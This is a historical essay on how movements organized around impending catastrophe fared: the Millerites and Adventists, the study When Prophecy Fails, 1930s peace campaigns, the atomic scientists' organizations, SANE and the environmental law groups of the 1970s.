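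Miller began preaching in 1831 and hoped churches of every denomination would take up his message. The campaign stayed small until 1839, when he won over Joshua Himes, whose Boston chapel later hosted the Sabbath convention that Garrison attended. Himes started a newspaper, *Signs of the Times*, raised money, booked lectures and in 1842 commissioned a tent that seated more than four thousand people. The Millerites put out about four million copies of their publications in four years. The Adventist historian Froom (1954), in *The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers, vol. 4*, describes a New York paper that printed ten thousand copies a day for several weeks. Himes's helpers also put bundles of literature on outgoing ships and left copies with lighthouse keepers.

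Froom writes that 130 camp meetings reached half a million people between 1842 and 1844. He puts attendance at four to ten thousand a meeting. Even at four thousand each, total attendance would be about half a million, so he may be counting visits rather than people. Christianity Today estimates that more than 50,000 people believed Miller.

Miller had wanted believers to stay in their own churches, but many of their ministers ridiculed his message. From the summer of 1843, churches began to expel those who preached it, so believers increasingly worshipped together. As Froom notes, the movement had no rules for church order and no way to discipline unruly members, because it expected the world to end before it needed them.

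### 22 October 1844

At first Miller named only a year for Christ's return. Pressed to be exact, he said it would probably happen between 21 March 1843 and 21 March 1844. When that period ended, he stayed calm and reminded his followers "how fallible we are". They wanted a more definite date. In the summer of 1844 Samuel Snow, a little-known preacher, announced that he had found the error in the calculation and that Christ would come on the Jewish Day of Atonement, 22 October 1844.

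Himes and Miller doubted the new date but accepted it when they saw its effect on believers. Himes wrote that the earlier predictions had not made as good an impression, and concluded, "I dare not oppose it." He was judging the prediction by the devotion it inspired, which had no bearing on whether it was true. In the 16 October issue of his weekly paper, he told readers that he had no plans for another issue.

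Many believers acted on the date. They settled their affairs and gave money for publicity. Some gave everything, while others felt guilty for keeping some back. Some left jobs or homes, and some farmers left their crops in the fields. Ryrie thinks the stories of crowds waiting on hilltops in white robes are mostly malicious inventions. One man who had supposedly died leaping from a treetop wrote to his local paper to deny it. According to the historian Gary Land, scholars had stopped treating the Millerites as fanatics by the mid-1990s.

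### After the disappointment

Some Millerites abandoned the movement when Christ did not come. Himes organized relief funds for people who had given up their livelihoods, and he successfully answered accusations that he had profited from the excitement. He and Miller admitted that the prediction had been wrong, and Miller warned against setting more dates.

Others could not accept that such a powerful experience had come from a mistake. One group decided that the world had entered its final sabbath and that nobody should work. The men rebuked the women for working, but changed their minds when nobody cooked. Other Millerites joined the Shakers, a celibate sect who taught that Christ's return was gradual and had already begun. Enoch Jacobs urged fellow Adventists to follow him because the Shakers offered "Advent work" in place of "Advent talk". He later left, reportedly because he was unwilling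 to live in celibacy apart from his wife.

In April 1845 about sixty delegates met in Albany, New York, to reunite what was left of the movement. *Mutual Conference at Albany* quotes their stated aim, which was to be better able "to act in concert". They agreed on ten principles, which said that Christ would come soon but gave no date, and they resolved to keep preaching to everyone. They also condemned "new tests" of faith, which covered claims to special revelation, the refusal to work and probably worship on Saturdays. Froom argues that the delegates thereby cut off the future Seventh-day Adventists along with the fanatics. This is clear only in hindsight, because nobody in 1845 could have known which of several odd minorities would last. Most delegates expected the end within a year and did not know that they were founding denominations.

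### How the sabbath-keepers built a church

On the morning after the disappointment, Hiram Edson, a Millerite who had kept watch all night, concluded that the Millerites had the right date but had expected the wrong event. He now believed that the sanctuary in Daniel was in heaven, and that Christ had entered its inner room to prepare for the last judgment. Ellen Harmon, a seventeen-year-old from Maine, had visions that supported this view. She married James White, a young preacher who became her publisher. They believed at first that the door of salvation had shut in October 1844, so they looked for followers only among former Millerites. They also began to keep Saturday as the sabbath. In 1846 the group had about fifty members.

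The shut-door doctrine became awkward once outsiders wanted to join and members had children. By 1851 the Whites had quietly dropped it. They also rejected any new dates and taught that Christ was now examining the record of humanity's sins. This could take any length of time, so no event on earth could disprove the teaching.

The group needed more than a belief that could not be proved wrong to hold it together, and it had few ministers and almost no buildings. James White had started a small paper in 1849, which kept scattered believers in touch, and in 1855 he moved the press to Battle Creek, Michigan. Since anyone could claim to preach for the group, leading ministers began in 1853 to sign cards vouching for preachers they trusted. From 1859 they asked members for small weekly gifts so that ministers could work full time.

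Property caused a harder argument. White held the press in his own name, so his heirs or creditors could have claimed what the members had paid for. To own it together, the members had to form a legal body and choose a name. Many remembered being expelled from other churches, and the Millerite preacher George Storrs had taught that any church became Babylon, the Bible's symbol of corrupt power, as soon as people organized it. They reluctantly chose the name Seventh-day Adventist in 1860 and incorporated a publishing association the next year.

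In May 1863 delegates from the state conferences met in Battle Creek and formed a General Conference to direct the whole church, which had about 3,500 members. Because the state conferences chose the delegates, nobody could win control by packing the meeting with supporters, as both sides had tried to do at the American Anti-Slavery Society in 1840. The church opened a health institute in 1866 and a college in 1874. The Whites reconciled these projects with the belief that the end was near by teaching that God had allowed the delay so that believers could make themselves holy, partly by caring for the body and mind.

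The Seventh-day Adventist Church had 24,372,139 members at the end of 2025, according to Adventist Atlas' *Seventh-day Adventist Church World Statistics for 2025*. *Adventist Church Marks 100 Years of Working Policy* (Stevens, 2026) reports that in October 2026 its leaders marked the centenary of their administrative rule book with a birthday cake. "It's not because we are still here that we celebrate", the church's secretary told them. The church has lasted partly by recruiting members faster than it loses them. Of the 47 million people who belonged to it at some time between 1965 and 2024, at least 20.29 million, about 43 per cent, left (Adventist Archives, 2025).

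The Adventists who stayed with Miller began with far more followers. Two denominations grew out of the Albany conference. One, the Evangelical Adventists, later died out. It had 1,147 American members in 1908, when the Seventh-day Adventists had 64,332, according to *William Miller*, a biographical article that also repeats the story of the robes. The other, the Advent Christians, survives as a small church. Its congregations governed themselves, and according to *Second Adventists Or Adventists*, they decided to call a general conference in 1875, twelve years after the Seventh-day Adventists formed theirs.

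Organization is probably only part of the explanation. The Evangelical Adventists formed a central association in 1858 and disappeared anyway. Their beliefs were close to those of other conservative Protestants, so a member could move to an ordinary church without giving up much, while a Seventh-day Adventist who did the same had to give up the Saturday sabbath.

### *When Prophecy Fails*

In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter argued that people who are deeply committed to a belief, and who have fellow believers around them, will keep it after events disprove it and will try harder to convert others. Holding a belief that the facts contradict causes discomfort, which Festinger called cognitive dissonance, and each convert eases it. They cited the Millerites as one historical example.

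Their main evidence came from a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin said that beings from other planets had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would send flying saucers to rescue her followers. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe. No saucers came. Early on the 21st, Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members who had been turning reporters away now contacted the press, and the psychologists presented this as the burst of recruiting they had predicted.

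Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to challenge this account. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted flood. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's chief followers, had sent announcements to editors, and the psychologists' own notes describe members working hard to convert five teenage boys. The group broke up soon after the date passed. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and she never defended the prediction in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

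The observers also influenced the group they were studying. Members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after he came back and declared that his doubts had gone. Another observer invented a dream in which a shining man saved her from a flood, and Martin took it as independent confirmation. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the psychologists and their observers made up a third of the group.

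Some of Kelly's evidence can be read another way. Laughead suggested afterwards that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", and he and Martin went on believing in messages from space. Aaron Gulyas, a historian interviewed by The Debrief, thinks Kelly should have paid more attention to this. Kelly counts only belief in the flood prophecy itself, which seems fair, since the absence of a flood did not disprove the existence of aliens. But Laughead's remark resembles a pattern Melton described in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), where he argued that groups typically decide that the predicted event did happen, but invisibly, as Edson had decided in 1844.

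Melton also thought that groups generally survive a failed prophecy. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that they usually do not, and that scholars believed otherwise because groups that last are easier to find. Two of the five groups Melton listed as survivors had fallen apart immediately. Kelly also finds that groups that base a prediction on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, fare better than those that rely on one person's revelations. This may help explain why Miller's followers left churches behind while Martin's left nothing.

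The 1956 claim is still plausible in a narrower form, in which some committed believers, if they have company, reinterpret a failed prediction and keep the wider belief behind it. The claim about recruiting has little support. Later researchers did not find an increase in recruiting in a Pentecostal group or a Baha'i group, and they found that failed dates hurt recruiting among Jehovah's Witnesses. The early sabbath-keepers had stopped seeking outside converts for several years. The theory of cognitive dissonance has other support, including laboratory experiments, so it does not depend on what happened in Martin's group.

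### Warnings with dates

Naming a day helped the Millerites recruit and raise money, but it made the movement's credibility depend on that day. Followers and critics had demanded a precise date, yet the evidence for 22 October was no better than it had been for "about 1843". The error did the most harm to the people who had acted on it. A movement that asks people to leave their jobs or spend their savings ought to plan how to help them if the prediction fails, but Himes had to improvise that help afterward.

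Campaigners who claim to follow evidence would give up that claim if they copied the Seventh-day Adventists' solution by moving a predicted catastrophe to a place where nobody could observe it. They can instead say beforehand which observations would change their minds, and revise their views if those observations occur.

Miller's failure is very little evidence about whether a forecast based on measurement, such as a climate deadline or an AI timeline, is correct. Such forecasts usually deal in probabilities. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a danger is real, and that a real danger would have a one-in-five chance of striking by a certain year. If the year passes quietly, the probability that the danger is real falls only from 50 to about 44 per cent. Snow's prediction allowed no such margin, so one uneventful day refuted it. People can also avert some dangers, so a quiet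 year may mean that the warning worked, but nobody could have averted the Second Coming. Most of the public will never see the probabilities, however, and campaigners who present a one-in-five chance as a fixed date will probably get the same reception as Miller when that date passes.

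## Peace campaigns and atomic scientists, 1936 to 1963

Like the Millerites, American pacifists in the mid-1930s believed a catastrophe was close. They expected another world war but thought the United States could stay out of it if enough people pressed Congress for strong neutrality laws.

### A campaign built to end

Ray Newton, who ran the peace work of the Quakers' American Friends Service Committee, proposed a national campaign. More than a hundred pacifists met for three days in December 1935 to plan it, and the Emergency Peace Campaign opened its Philadelphia office in February 1936. The Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Emergency Peace Campaign Records* describes the public launch that April, when Eleanor Roosevelt and George Lansbury, a former leader of the British Labour Party, spoke on national radio.

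Kleidman reports that the campaign had almost $2 million a year (in 1984 dollars), mainly from wealthy Quaker families, and a staff of 200 at its peak. He dates the peak to early 1936, but the campaign didn't open its twenty area offices until January 1937, so 1937 seems more likely. The staff lobbied Congress, wrote publicity and sent well-known speakers on tour. There were almost 1,700 local chapters, but most were just one or two people who helped put on meetings that the national office had planned. The campaign had three or four thousand volunteers in total, or no more than twenty per staff member.

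The campaign's founders did not want it to last, for several reasons. The pacifists feared that a permanent campaign would rival their own organizations, since far more Americans wanted to stay out of a war than rejected all war. The liberal internationalists in the coalition doubted neutrality and did not want a standing lobby for it. The Quaker donors already supported the pacifist groups, and the leaders suspected they would resist a second long commitment. The top staff also stayed on the payrolls of their own organizations throughout, and by closing the campaign they protected those employers, as Michels thought officials would.

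The founders closed the campaign at the end of 1937, slightly ahead of schedule, and every local chapter closed with it. The campaign gave other peace groups the names of more than 23,000 pacifists and near-pacifists. The Friends took over its student work, and a coalition called the National Peace Conference continued some of its other work. War began in Europe twenty months later. The founders had planned for a two-year emergency, and the danger they feared was still growing when the campaign ended, though a permanent campaign might well have changed nothing.

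### The atomic scientists

The next urgent peace movement began among the people who had built the atomic bomb. In June 1945, scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, urged the government not to use the weapon on Japan, warning that this would start an arms race. After Hiroshima, scientists at Chicago and other project sites formed local associations. The Chicago association began publishing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December, according to the University of Chicago Library's *Guide to the atomic scientists of Chicago records 1943-1955* (2007).

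The local associations formed a federation in the autumn of 1945, soon called the Federation of American Scientists, and set up a headquarters in Washington. About 90 per cent of the Manhattan Project's scientists supported the federation's mission, according to Briggle in *Federation of American Scientists*, but far fewer joined. It had some 3,000 members at its height, according to Wittner in *Nuclear Protest Movements*.

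The Federation first fought over who would control atomic energy in the United States. Many scientists distrusted the military and disliked wartime secrecy, so they opposed a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role. They backed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon, which became law in 1946 and created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. *Our History*, the Federation's own account, calls the Federation "instrumental" in passing the law. Briggle counts the commission as a major success for the campaign but thinks the Federation's contribution is hard to assess. The commission was a lasting result, but the American arsenal still grew enormously under civilian control in the 1950s.

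The scientists failed to achieve their larger aim, international control of atomic weapons. The United States proposed a plan at the United Nations in 1946, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. As the Cold War set in, the American public came to fear the Soviet Union more than the bomb, and the Federation lost members and influence.

### Einstein's Emergency Committee

The Federation was short of money even before then. By September 1946 it owed $10,000, although it had spent only about $23,000 in the first eight months of the year. The scientists' best hope of raising more was the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, a handful of famous researchers chaired by Albert Einstein. *Once More Into the Breach* (Arms Control Today, 2021) recounts that Einstein announced the committee's formation in Princeton in 1946. It was meant to educate the public and raise funds for other groups doing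 the same.

Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) reported that the committee's first appeal brought in nearly $100,000 and that Einstein opened a drive for $1 million in November. Tax rules prevented the committee from paying for the Federation's lobbying, so it supported the *Bulletin* and several educational bodies. The scientists created one of these, the Association of Scientists for Atomic Education, largely to receive the money.

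In McCarthy and Zald's terms, the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists was an isolated organization, with about 15,000 donors and no chapters. It found many of these donors through lists that earlier supporters supplied. One of its letters (1947) began, "I write to you for help at the suggestion of a friend". The professional fundraiser, Harold Oram, warned in his contract that the scientists would need to be willing to speak at meetings and help with the mailings: "Without that cooperation we cannot hope for success."

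The committee also depended on its members agreeing with each other. In 1946 they could all say that there was no secret to keep, no defence against the bomb and no solution except international control. Once the talks at the United Nations had stalled, they disagreed about what should happen next. Some, including Einstein, wanted a world government. Others wanted to give the United Nations more time, and the chemist Harold Urey considered an alliance of countries willing to give up some sovereignty. In April 1948 only eight of the committee's twelve members signed a statement that asked for little more than further education and continued faith in the United Nations. Oram told them that an appeal for money had to present a point of view, and that they no longer shared one. They stopped raising funds that June. The education association, which had relied on them, disbanded.

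The committee concluded that teaching people about atomic energy was "a long-range task which cannot be solved on an emergency basis". When it dissolved in 1951, Einstein wanted to give its remaining money to the Quakers. He complained that the *Bulletin* had become merely a source of neutral information. His colleagues gave the money to the *Bulletin* instead.

### Why the *Bulletin* and the Federation survived

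The *Bulletin*'s willingness to print opposing views disappointed Einstein, but it probably helped the journal survive. A journal can print the case for world government one month and the case against it the next, whereas a committee that writes appeal letters has to choose a side. Subscribers also got a journal to read for their money, whether or not they agreed with the editors.

The *Bulletin* expressed urgency without naming a date. In 1947 it put a clock on its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight, with midnight standing for catastrophe. The editors moved the hands back to 17 minutes in 1991, as the Cold War ended, and forward to 90 seconds in 2023, as Meyer notes in *How to Save the World*, though he credits the clock to the Federation. A quiet year can't discredit the clock as 23 October 1844 discredited the Millerites. But no event can confirm it either, so its authority depends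 on the reputation of the people who set it. In 2026 the *Bulletin* still appears every two months.

The Federation had members and local chapters, and it could run on very little money. Some of its work also did not depend on public alarm. Government scientists needed security clearances, which officials often refused without giving a reason. The Federation surveyed scientists about this and pressed for fairer procedures, and the government eventually adopted many of its recommendations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Early FAS and the FBI*. This help with a threat to their careers gave members a reason to keep paying dues.

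Even so, the Federation barely survived. It had about thirty chapters in the 1950s and two by 1970. In 1969 its budget was about $7,000 and volunteers did most of the work. In 1970 it appointed Jeremy Stone as president, and for five years he was the only employee. He wrote a monthly newsletter, and membership grew by 450 per cent between 1970 and 1974. Without Stone the Federation might well have closed, and its twenty lean years would then look like gradual decline rather than the kind of patient survival Taylor describes in the National Woman's Party.

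Stone also ended the chapter system, and the two remaining chapters became independent organizations, one of them the Union of Concerned Scientists. The Federation recovered by giving up the structure that McCarthy and Zald thought more stable, but it suffered the instability they predicted. By 2004 members' dues provided only $125,000 of its $3 million budget, or about 4 per cent, and most of the rest came from foundations. In its anniversary newsletter, *Federation Celebrates Its 50th Anniversary!* (1995), it had already asked supporters for capital to cover gaps between foundation grants, because several of its project directors had reached the end of a funding cycle.

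Since 2018 the Federation has put more effort into helping experts change government policy in many fields, while continuing to study nuclear weapons. This change fits its original constitution, though it can look like goal displacement. The constitution committed the Federation to examining any scientific development that might endanger peace or safety, and to policies that would spread the benefits of science. The founders wrote aims broad enough to still apply after the fight over the McMahon Act ended.

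### Pugwash

Einstein and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell issued an appeal against nuclear war in 1955. Two years later, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss arms control, and they kept meeting under the Pugwash name. The participants came as individuals and talked in private, so they could explore ideas their governments had not endorsed.

Pugwash did not need a mass membership or public excitement, and a treaty gave its participants more to discuss. In 1995 it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had long led it. Maintaining it still took work, and the Federation of American Scientists honoured its own former chairman, John Holdren, for helping to sustain Pugwash over two decades. The Federation suggested that Pugwash would not have won the prize without him.

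Private meetings leave little evidence of their influence, and scientists who advise quietly have no voters to back them if officials ignore the advice. Meyer argues that experts turn to the public mainly when they are losing an argument inside government. Opponents of nuclear testing were losing such an argument by 1957.

### SANE's unexpected members

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini atoll spread radioactive fallout over a wide area of the Pacific and harmed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. People who had tried not to think about nuclear war now worried about fallout in the air. In 1957 pacifists formed the Committee for Nonviolent Action to oppose testing through direct protest. That same year Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, and other critics of testing formed the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE.

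SANE's founders planned to lobby officials and educate the public, with a little local outreach. They announced the organization on 15 November 1957 and placed striking newspaper advertisements. Readers responded by starting chapters, some in places where people had already begun organizing on their own. SANE soon had 175 chapters and, by Wittner's count, some 25,000 members. Kleidman estimates that 4,000 to 7,000 of them were active volunteers, assuming 20 to 40 per chapter, though elsewhere he gives a figure as low as 3,000.

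SANE's national office never had more than 12 paid staff, none of whom was a full-time organizer. Its budget never exceeded $760,000 in 1984 dollars, well under half of what the Emergency Peace Campaign had spent each year. The local groups mostly ran themselves, and their leaders soon demanded and got a large role in national policy. For a few years SANE had, almost by accident, the kind of membership that the founders of that campaign had deliberately avoided.

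The Committee for Nonviolent Action stayed very small. Its members sailed into the Pacific test zone and blockaded missile factories and launch sites, sometimes breaking the law. All but one of them were unpaid. They travelled to a site, protested and went home, without forming chapters or ties with local people. The group needed little money and had few members to lose, but it had no way to turn the attention it won into a larger organization.

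Because the lobbyists and the protesters had separate organizations from the start, they didn't have to vote on whether lobbyists should also trespass on missile bases. This was an advantage over the American Anti-Slavery Society, whose factions shared one organization until it split in 1840. It is harder to tell whether the protesters' example helped or harmed SANE, because many other groups were campaigning at the same time.

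### Accusations of communism

In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd charged that communists had infiltrated SANE. Paradowski (2022), in *SANE (National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy)*, calls Cousins's response confused. Many volunteers thought the response was timid and quit. The leaders also made the chapters accept new charters that reduced their independence, which probably added to the resentment.

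The communist movement ran its own peace campaigns, which attacked Western nuclear weapons and ignored Soviet ones. The public often confused these with the campaign that Cousins and his colleagues ran. An organization that seemed to be on the Soviet side could not have persuaded many senators to vote for a test ban.

But the atomic scientists had already tried giving way to anticommunist pressure, with poor results. In 1946 a congressional committee began to investigate them, and leaders of the Federation of American Scientists grew anxious about Daniel Melcher, who directed their main educational body, the National Committee on Atomic Information. Some of them thought his writing followed the communist line. They dismissed him that July, and 13 of the 14 other staff resigned. Officials remained suspicious. The Navy sent one of its scientists to join a local chapter and report on it, and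 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission later asked whether the Federation belonged on the government's list of subversive organizations. Decades later, the Federation learned from the files that the FBI had investigated it and had not found that communists controlled it.

Two years after the scientists dismissed Melcher, a congressional committee called the physicist Edward Condon a weak link in atomic security. This time the Federation, the Emergency Committee and several professional societies defended the accused man in public. A dinner in his honour in New York was a success, and people who could not attend sent donations to the *Bulletin*. Condon received his clearance that summer, though later accusations drove him out of government work. He was far more famous than Melcher and had powerful friends, so the two cases are not a fair test of the two approaches. Still, defending Condon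 did less harm to the scientists' organizations than dismissing Melcher had.

### The treaty and the money

SANE kept campaigning after the losses of 1960. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, SANE called for worldwide protests and tried unsuccessfully to stop the United States from resuming its own tests. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Cousins carried messages between Washington and Moscow to help revive test ban negotiations. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in 1963, and SANE helped get it through the Senate. SANE shared the credit with many others, including Women Strike for Peace and the 11,000 scientists who had signed a petition organized by the chemist Linus Pauling.

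The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. Both countries went on testing and building weapons. But the fallout, which had brought most people to SANE, largely stopped. Kleidman writes that contributions then "dried up almost completely".

Meyer's general explanation is that people stop protesting when governments seem able to manage the problem, even if they have not solved it. He rejects the idea that the public simply gets tired of an issue. A movement gathers a broad coalition behind a demand simple enough to fit on a placard, and a partial concession makes that demand seem less urgent. Activists who wanted much more then have trouble calling the result a victory.

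Two other explanations fit the dates less well. The Vietnam War drew many activists away, but American involvement did not escalate until early 1965, after donations had fallen. The crisis of 1960 explains part of the decline, since Paradowski describes the treaty as speeding up a loss of members that had already begun, but it doesn't explain why the money disappeared so suddenly three years later.

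SANE declined more steeply because it relied on the small, scattered gifts that McCarthy and Zald thought unreliable. It had asked its chapters to contribute more, but could not or would not discipline those that refused. The American Anti-Slavery Society had also struggled to collect money from its state societies. SANE's chapters kept their money and their independence, and some remained strong while the national office shrank.

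SANE might have prepared for success by building a reserve while donations were high, or by agreeing in advance what to ask for after a test ban. Instead it looked for a new issue and chose Vietnam, which divided its members and led Cousins to resign. A few paid staff and a handful of chapters kept it going, and in 1969 it returned to nuclear weapons with a campaign against anti-missile systems.

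## Environmentalism from the 1960s: courts, members and splits

The fear of fallout that had drawn members to SANE's chapters also helped start the modern environmental movement. Barry Commoner, a biologist who had campaigned against nuclear tests, later wrote about pollution in general. In *Silent Spring* (1962), the biologist Rachel Carson compared pesticides to fallout and argued that one of them, DDT, was killing birds and building up in the food chain. Her book alarmed the public but led to few policy changes at first, according to The Washington Post (2023).

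### The emergency of 1970

Alarm about the environment grew in the late 1960s. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) with the words "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. In 1969 an oil well blew out off Santa Barbara, California, and oily debris on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland caught fire.

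On 22 April 1970, some 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC). Congress passed half a dozen major environmental laws within three years, "almost without serious opposition", according to the Wilson Quarterly (1987).

SANE's support had disappeared quickly after a victory. Environmentalists avoided such a severe loss partly because a few of them were already working through the courts.

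### The DDT suits

In 1965 a group of scientists on Long Island, all keen birdwatchers, met monthly in one another's living rooms. The county's mosquito commission was spraying DDT on the marshes, and the ospreys that fished there were laying eggs that broke in the nest. One of the scientists, Charles Wurster, wrote to a local newspaper about it. A lawyer, Victor Yannacone, phoned him the night the letter appeared, Wurster recalled in an interview that the Environmental Defense Fund republished after his death.

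Long Island residents had written to editors and their congressman about DDT spraying for ten years without result. In 1966 opponents sued the commission that did the spraying, and within weeks a judge ordered it to stop while the case went on. The judge later dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had no financial stake in the outcome and so lacked "standing", the right to bring a suit. By then the order had been in force for a year and newspapers had covered the scientists' testimony, and the commission never sprayed DDT on Long Island again.

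Ten of the campaigners incorporated the Environmental Defense Fund in 1967, with no office, staff or members. In its prospectus of about 1970, quoted by Stony Brook University Libraries, the fund argued that scientific testimony in court "exerts far greater influence on public policy" than the same knowledge in journals or on advisory panels. The atomic scientists had relied mainly on journals and panels.

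Judges kept dismissing the Fund's cases until 1970, when a federal appeals court in Washington accepted that the Fund had standing to challenge the government over DDT. The next year the same court ordered the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to begin proceedings to take DDT off the market. An official who heard the evidence advised against a ban, but the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, banned nearly all uses in 1972.

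The evidence had also improved while the lawyers argued. A British scientist measured peregrine eggshells in museum collections and found that those from 1947 onward, just after DDT came into wide use, were 18 per cent thinner than earlier ones. Researchers in Maryland then fed DDT to captive kestrels, whose eggshells became 15 per cent thinner than those of birds on clean food. The lawsuit lasted several years, which gave scientists time to do this work and a place to present it.

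In 1965 a federal appeals court let a conservation group challenge a power plant planned for Storm King Mountain, on the Hudson River. Wurster therefore overstated the Long Island scientists' originality when he said that nobody had used the courts to protect the environment before. Their innovation was to set up a permanent organization to bring such cases.

### The Ford Foundation's money

Lawsuits cost more than a few professors could afford. The Ford Foundation, then the richest in the United States, gave $100,000 to an Audubon Society fund for suits over DDT, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable. In 1970 the foundation started the NRDC with $410,000. The New York lawyers who had fought the Storm King plant and some law students, mostly from Yale, had both wanted to set up an environmental law firm. The two groups merged on Ford's recommendation, according to SNAC's *Natural Resources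 Defense Council*, an archival guide.

The Internal Revenue Service nearly put an end to foundation-funded law firms like the NRDC. In 1970 it refused the NRDC tax-exempt status for its legal work and threatened to refuse the other firms too, according to Sabin's *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order* (2015). The firms had influential supporters, including the dean of the University of Pennsylvania's law school, who told the Treasury that such firms helped him persuade students that they could change society without violence or disruption. Piven and Cloward thought elites usually supported organizations for this reason. The IRS gave way later that year.

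The environmental law groups' obvious weakness was their dependence on one donor, the Ford Foundation. A 1975 survey of 86 public-interest law groups, not all of them environmental, found that they employed 589 salaried lawyers. More than half of the $61 million they had received from donors in five years came from Ford, the Philanthropy Roundtable reports. Ford cut back its support in 1979, according to *The Environmental Complex*, a critical study by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The NRDC and the Environmental Defense Fund survived the loss because over the previous decade they had won other foundation grants and recruited tens of thousands of members by mail.

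### A law that private groups can enforce

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let any citizen sue a polluter who broke the law, or sue the EPA if it failed to do something the law required. Congress put similar "citizen-suit" clauses into most major environmental statutes that followed. A plaintiff must usually give 60 days' notice and cannot sue if the government is already diligently prosecuting the case. If the suit succeeds, the court can order the other side to pay the plaintiff's legal costs.

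Legal costs matter a great deal to a small organization. Environmental groups spent more than 4,000 hours of lawyers' time fighting the Alaska oil pipeline. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that they could not recover their fees, because the laws they had sued under did not provide for it.

*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2000, shows how a citizen suit works. Laidlaw ran a hazardous-waste incinerator in Roebuck, South Carolina, and had a permit to release treated water into the North Tyger River. The Clean Water Act required the company to measure and report its discharges. Between 1987 and 1995 it exceeded its mercury limit 489 times.

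In April 1992 Friends of the Earth and a local group gave notice that they would sue Laidlaw. The company's lawyer then asked the state to sue first, drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. The state settled for $100,000 on the last day before the environmentalists could file. They sued anyway, and the trial judge found that the state had not prosecuted diligently. To show standing, the groups cited members who lived near the river and had stopped fishing or swimming in it because they feared pollution. The judge fined Laidlaw $405,800, payable to the US Treasury. An appeals court dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it by seven votes to two.

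An organization with a lawyer could bring a suit like this in any year, whether or not the public was frightened or newspapers were covering river pollution. The company's own reports supplied the evidence, the statute set the standard, and a few local members gave the organization the right to sue. But the trial judge found no proof that the mercury had harmed the environment. A group that depends on enforcing statutes may spend years on small violations because the law covers them, and give less attention to a larger danger outside the statutes.

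### Agencies and professions

The laws of the 1970s also created permanent jobs for people outside the movement. The EPA opened in December 1970. One law required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, so the agencies hired biologists and consultants to write the studies. Companies hired specialists to help them comply with their permits. David Sive, a lawyer in the Storm King case, said in 1982 that no other field of law had "developed as explosively and dramatically".

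Professionals moved between these employers. James Moorman, for example, worked for two of the new law groups before running the Justice Department's division for land and natural resources. Such moves could be co-optation, since a lawyer who hopes for a government post may hesitate to embarrass the government. They also gave the EPA defenders whose careers were at stake. Anne Gorsuch, Ronald Reagan's first EPA administrator, cut the agency's budget and staff in the early 1980s. She resigned in 1983 during a dispute with Congress, and the agency recovered.

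The legal strategy may have damaged the political coalition that had passed the laws. According to a review in Jotwell, Sabin argues that the law groups attacked federal agencies from one side while conservatives attacked them from the other. The law groups' suits also delayed projects such as the Alaska pipeline, which employed the working-class voters the Democrats relied on. It is hard to say how many votes the Democrats lost as a result, since those voters had other reasons to leave the party.

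### Members by mail

In June 1966 the Sierra Club, a hiking and conservation society founded in 1892, placed newspaper advertisements against dams in the Grand Canyon. The tax authorities responded by revoking its charitable status for lobbying, according to InfluenceWatch's *Sierra Club*, so donors could no longer deduct their gifts. This hurt the club with large donors, but the controversy brought in thousands of new members, whose dues were seldom large enough to be worth deducting.

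Other groups looked for such members systematically. They rented lists of magazine subscribers or other organizations' donors and sent each person a letter describing a threat. Perhaps one or two in a hundred replied. The first gift often didn't cover the cost of finding the donor, so the groups made their money from renewals. Many donors did not renew, so the groups had to keep mailing strangers to maintain their membership.

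The fundraising letters worked better when an opponent held office. The Sierra Club's membership roughly doubled in the early 1980s, when Reagan's interior secretary, James Watt, was trying to open more public land to mining and drilling. This was partly the opposite of SANE's experience, because a group that raises money by mail can benefit from political defeat.

Greenpeace shows how fragile this income was. By 1990 it had more than two million supporters in the United States, most of them recruited by post. It then cut back on mailings, partly because it was embarrassed, as an environmental group, to print so much junk mail. By 1998 it had lost 85 per cent of its American members, as Robert Putnam reported in *Bowling Alone* (2000). McCarthy and Zald had predicted this kind of instability in isolated organizations.

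Putnam and the sociologist Theda Skocpol thought the damage went beyond unstable budgets. They argued that older American associations had taught members to run meetings and work with people unlike themselves, while the new ones asked members only for money. The directory counts by Walker and colleagues don't rebut this argument, because they treat anyone on a mailing list as a member.

Newsroom America's *Sierra Club Touts 2026 Advocacy Wins, Legal Fights Against Trump Administration* (2026) reports the Sierra Club's claim that 703,830 people took 918,729 actions that year, or about 1.3 each, including signing petitions, making calls and attending events. The club's 3,112 outings drew 23,639 people, about one for every thirty who took an action. Most supporters evidently do very little, but an office in Washington could not organize nearly that many outings without chapters.

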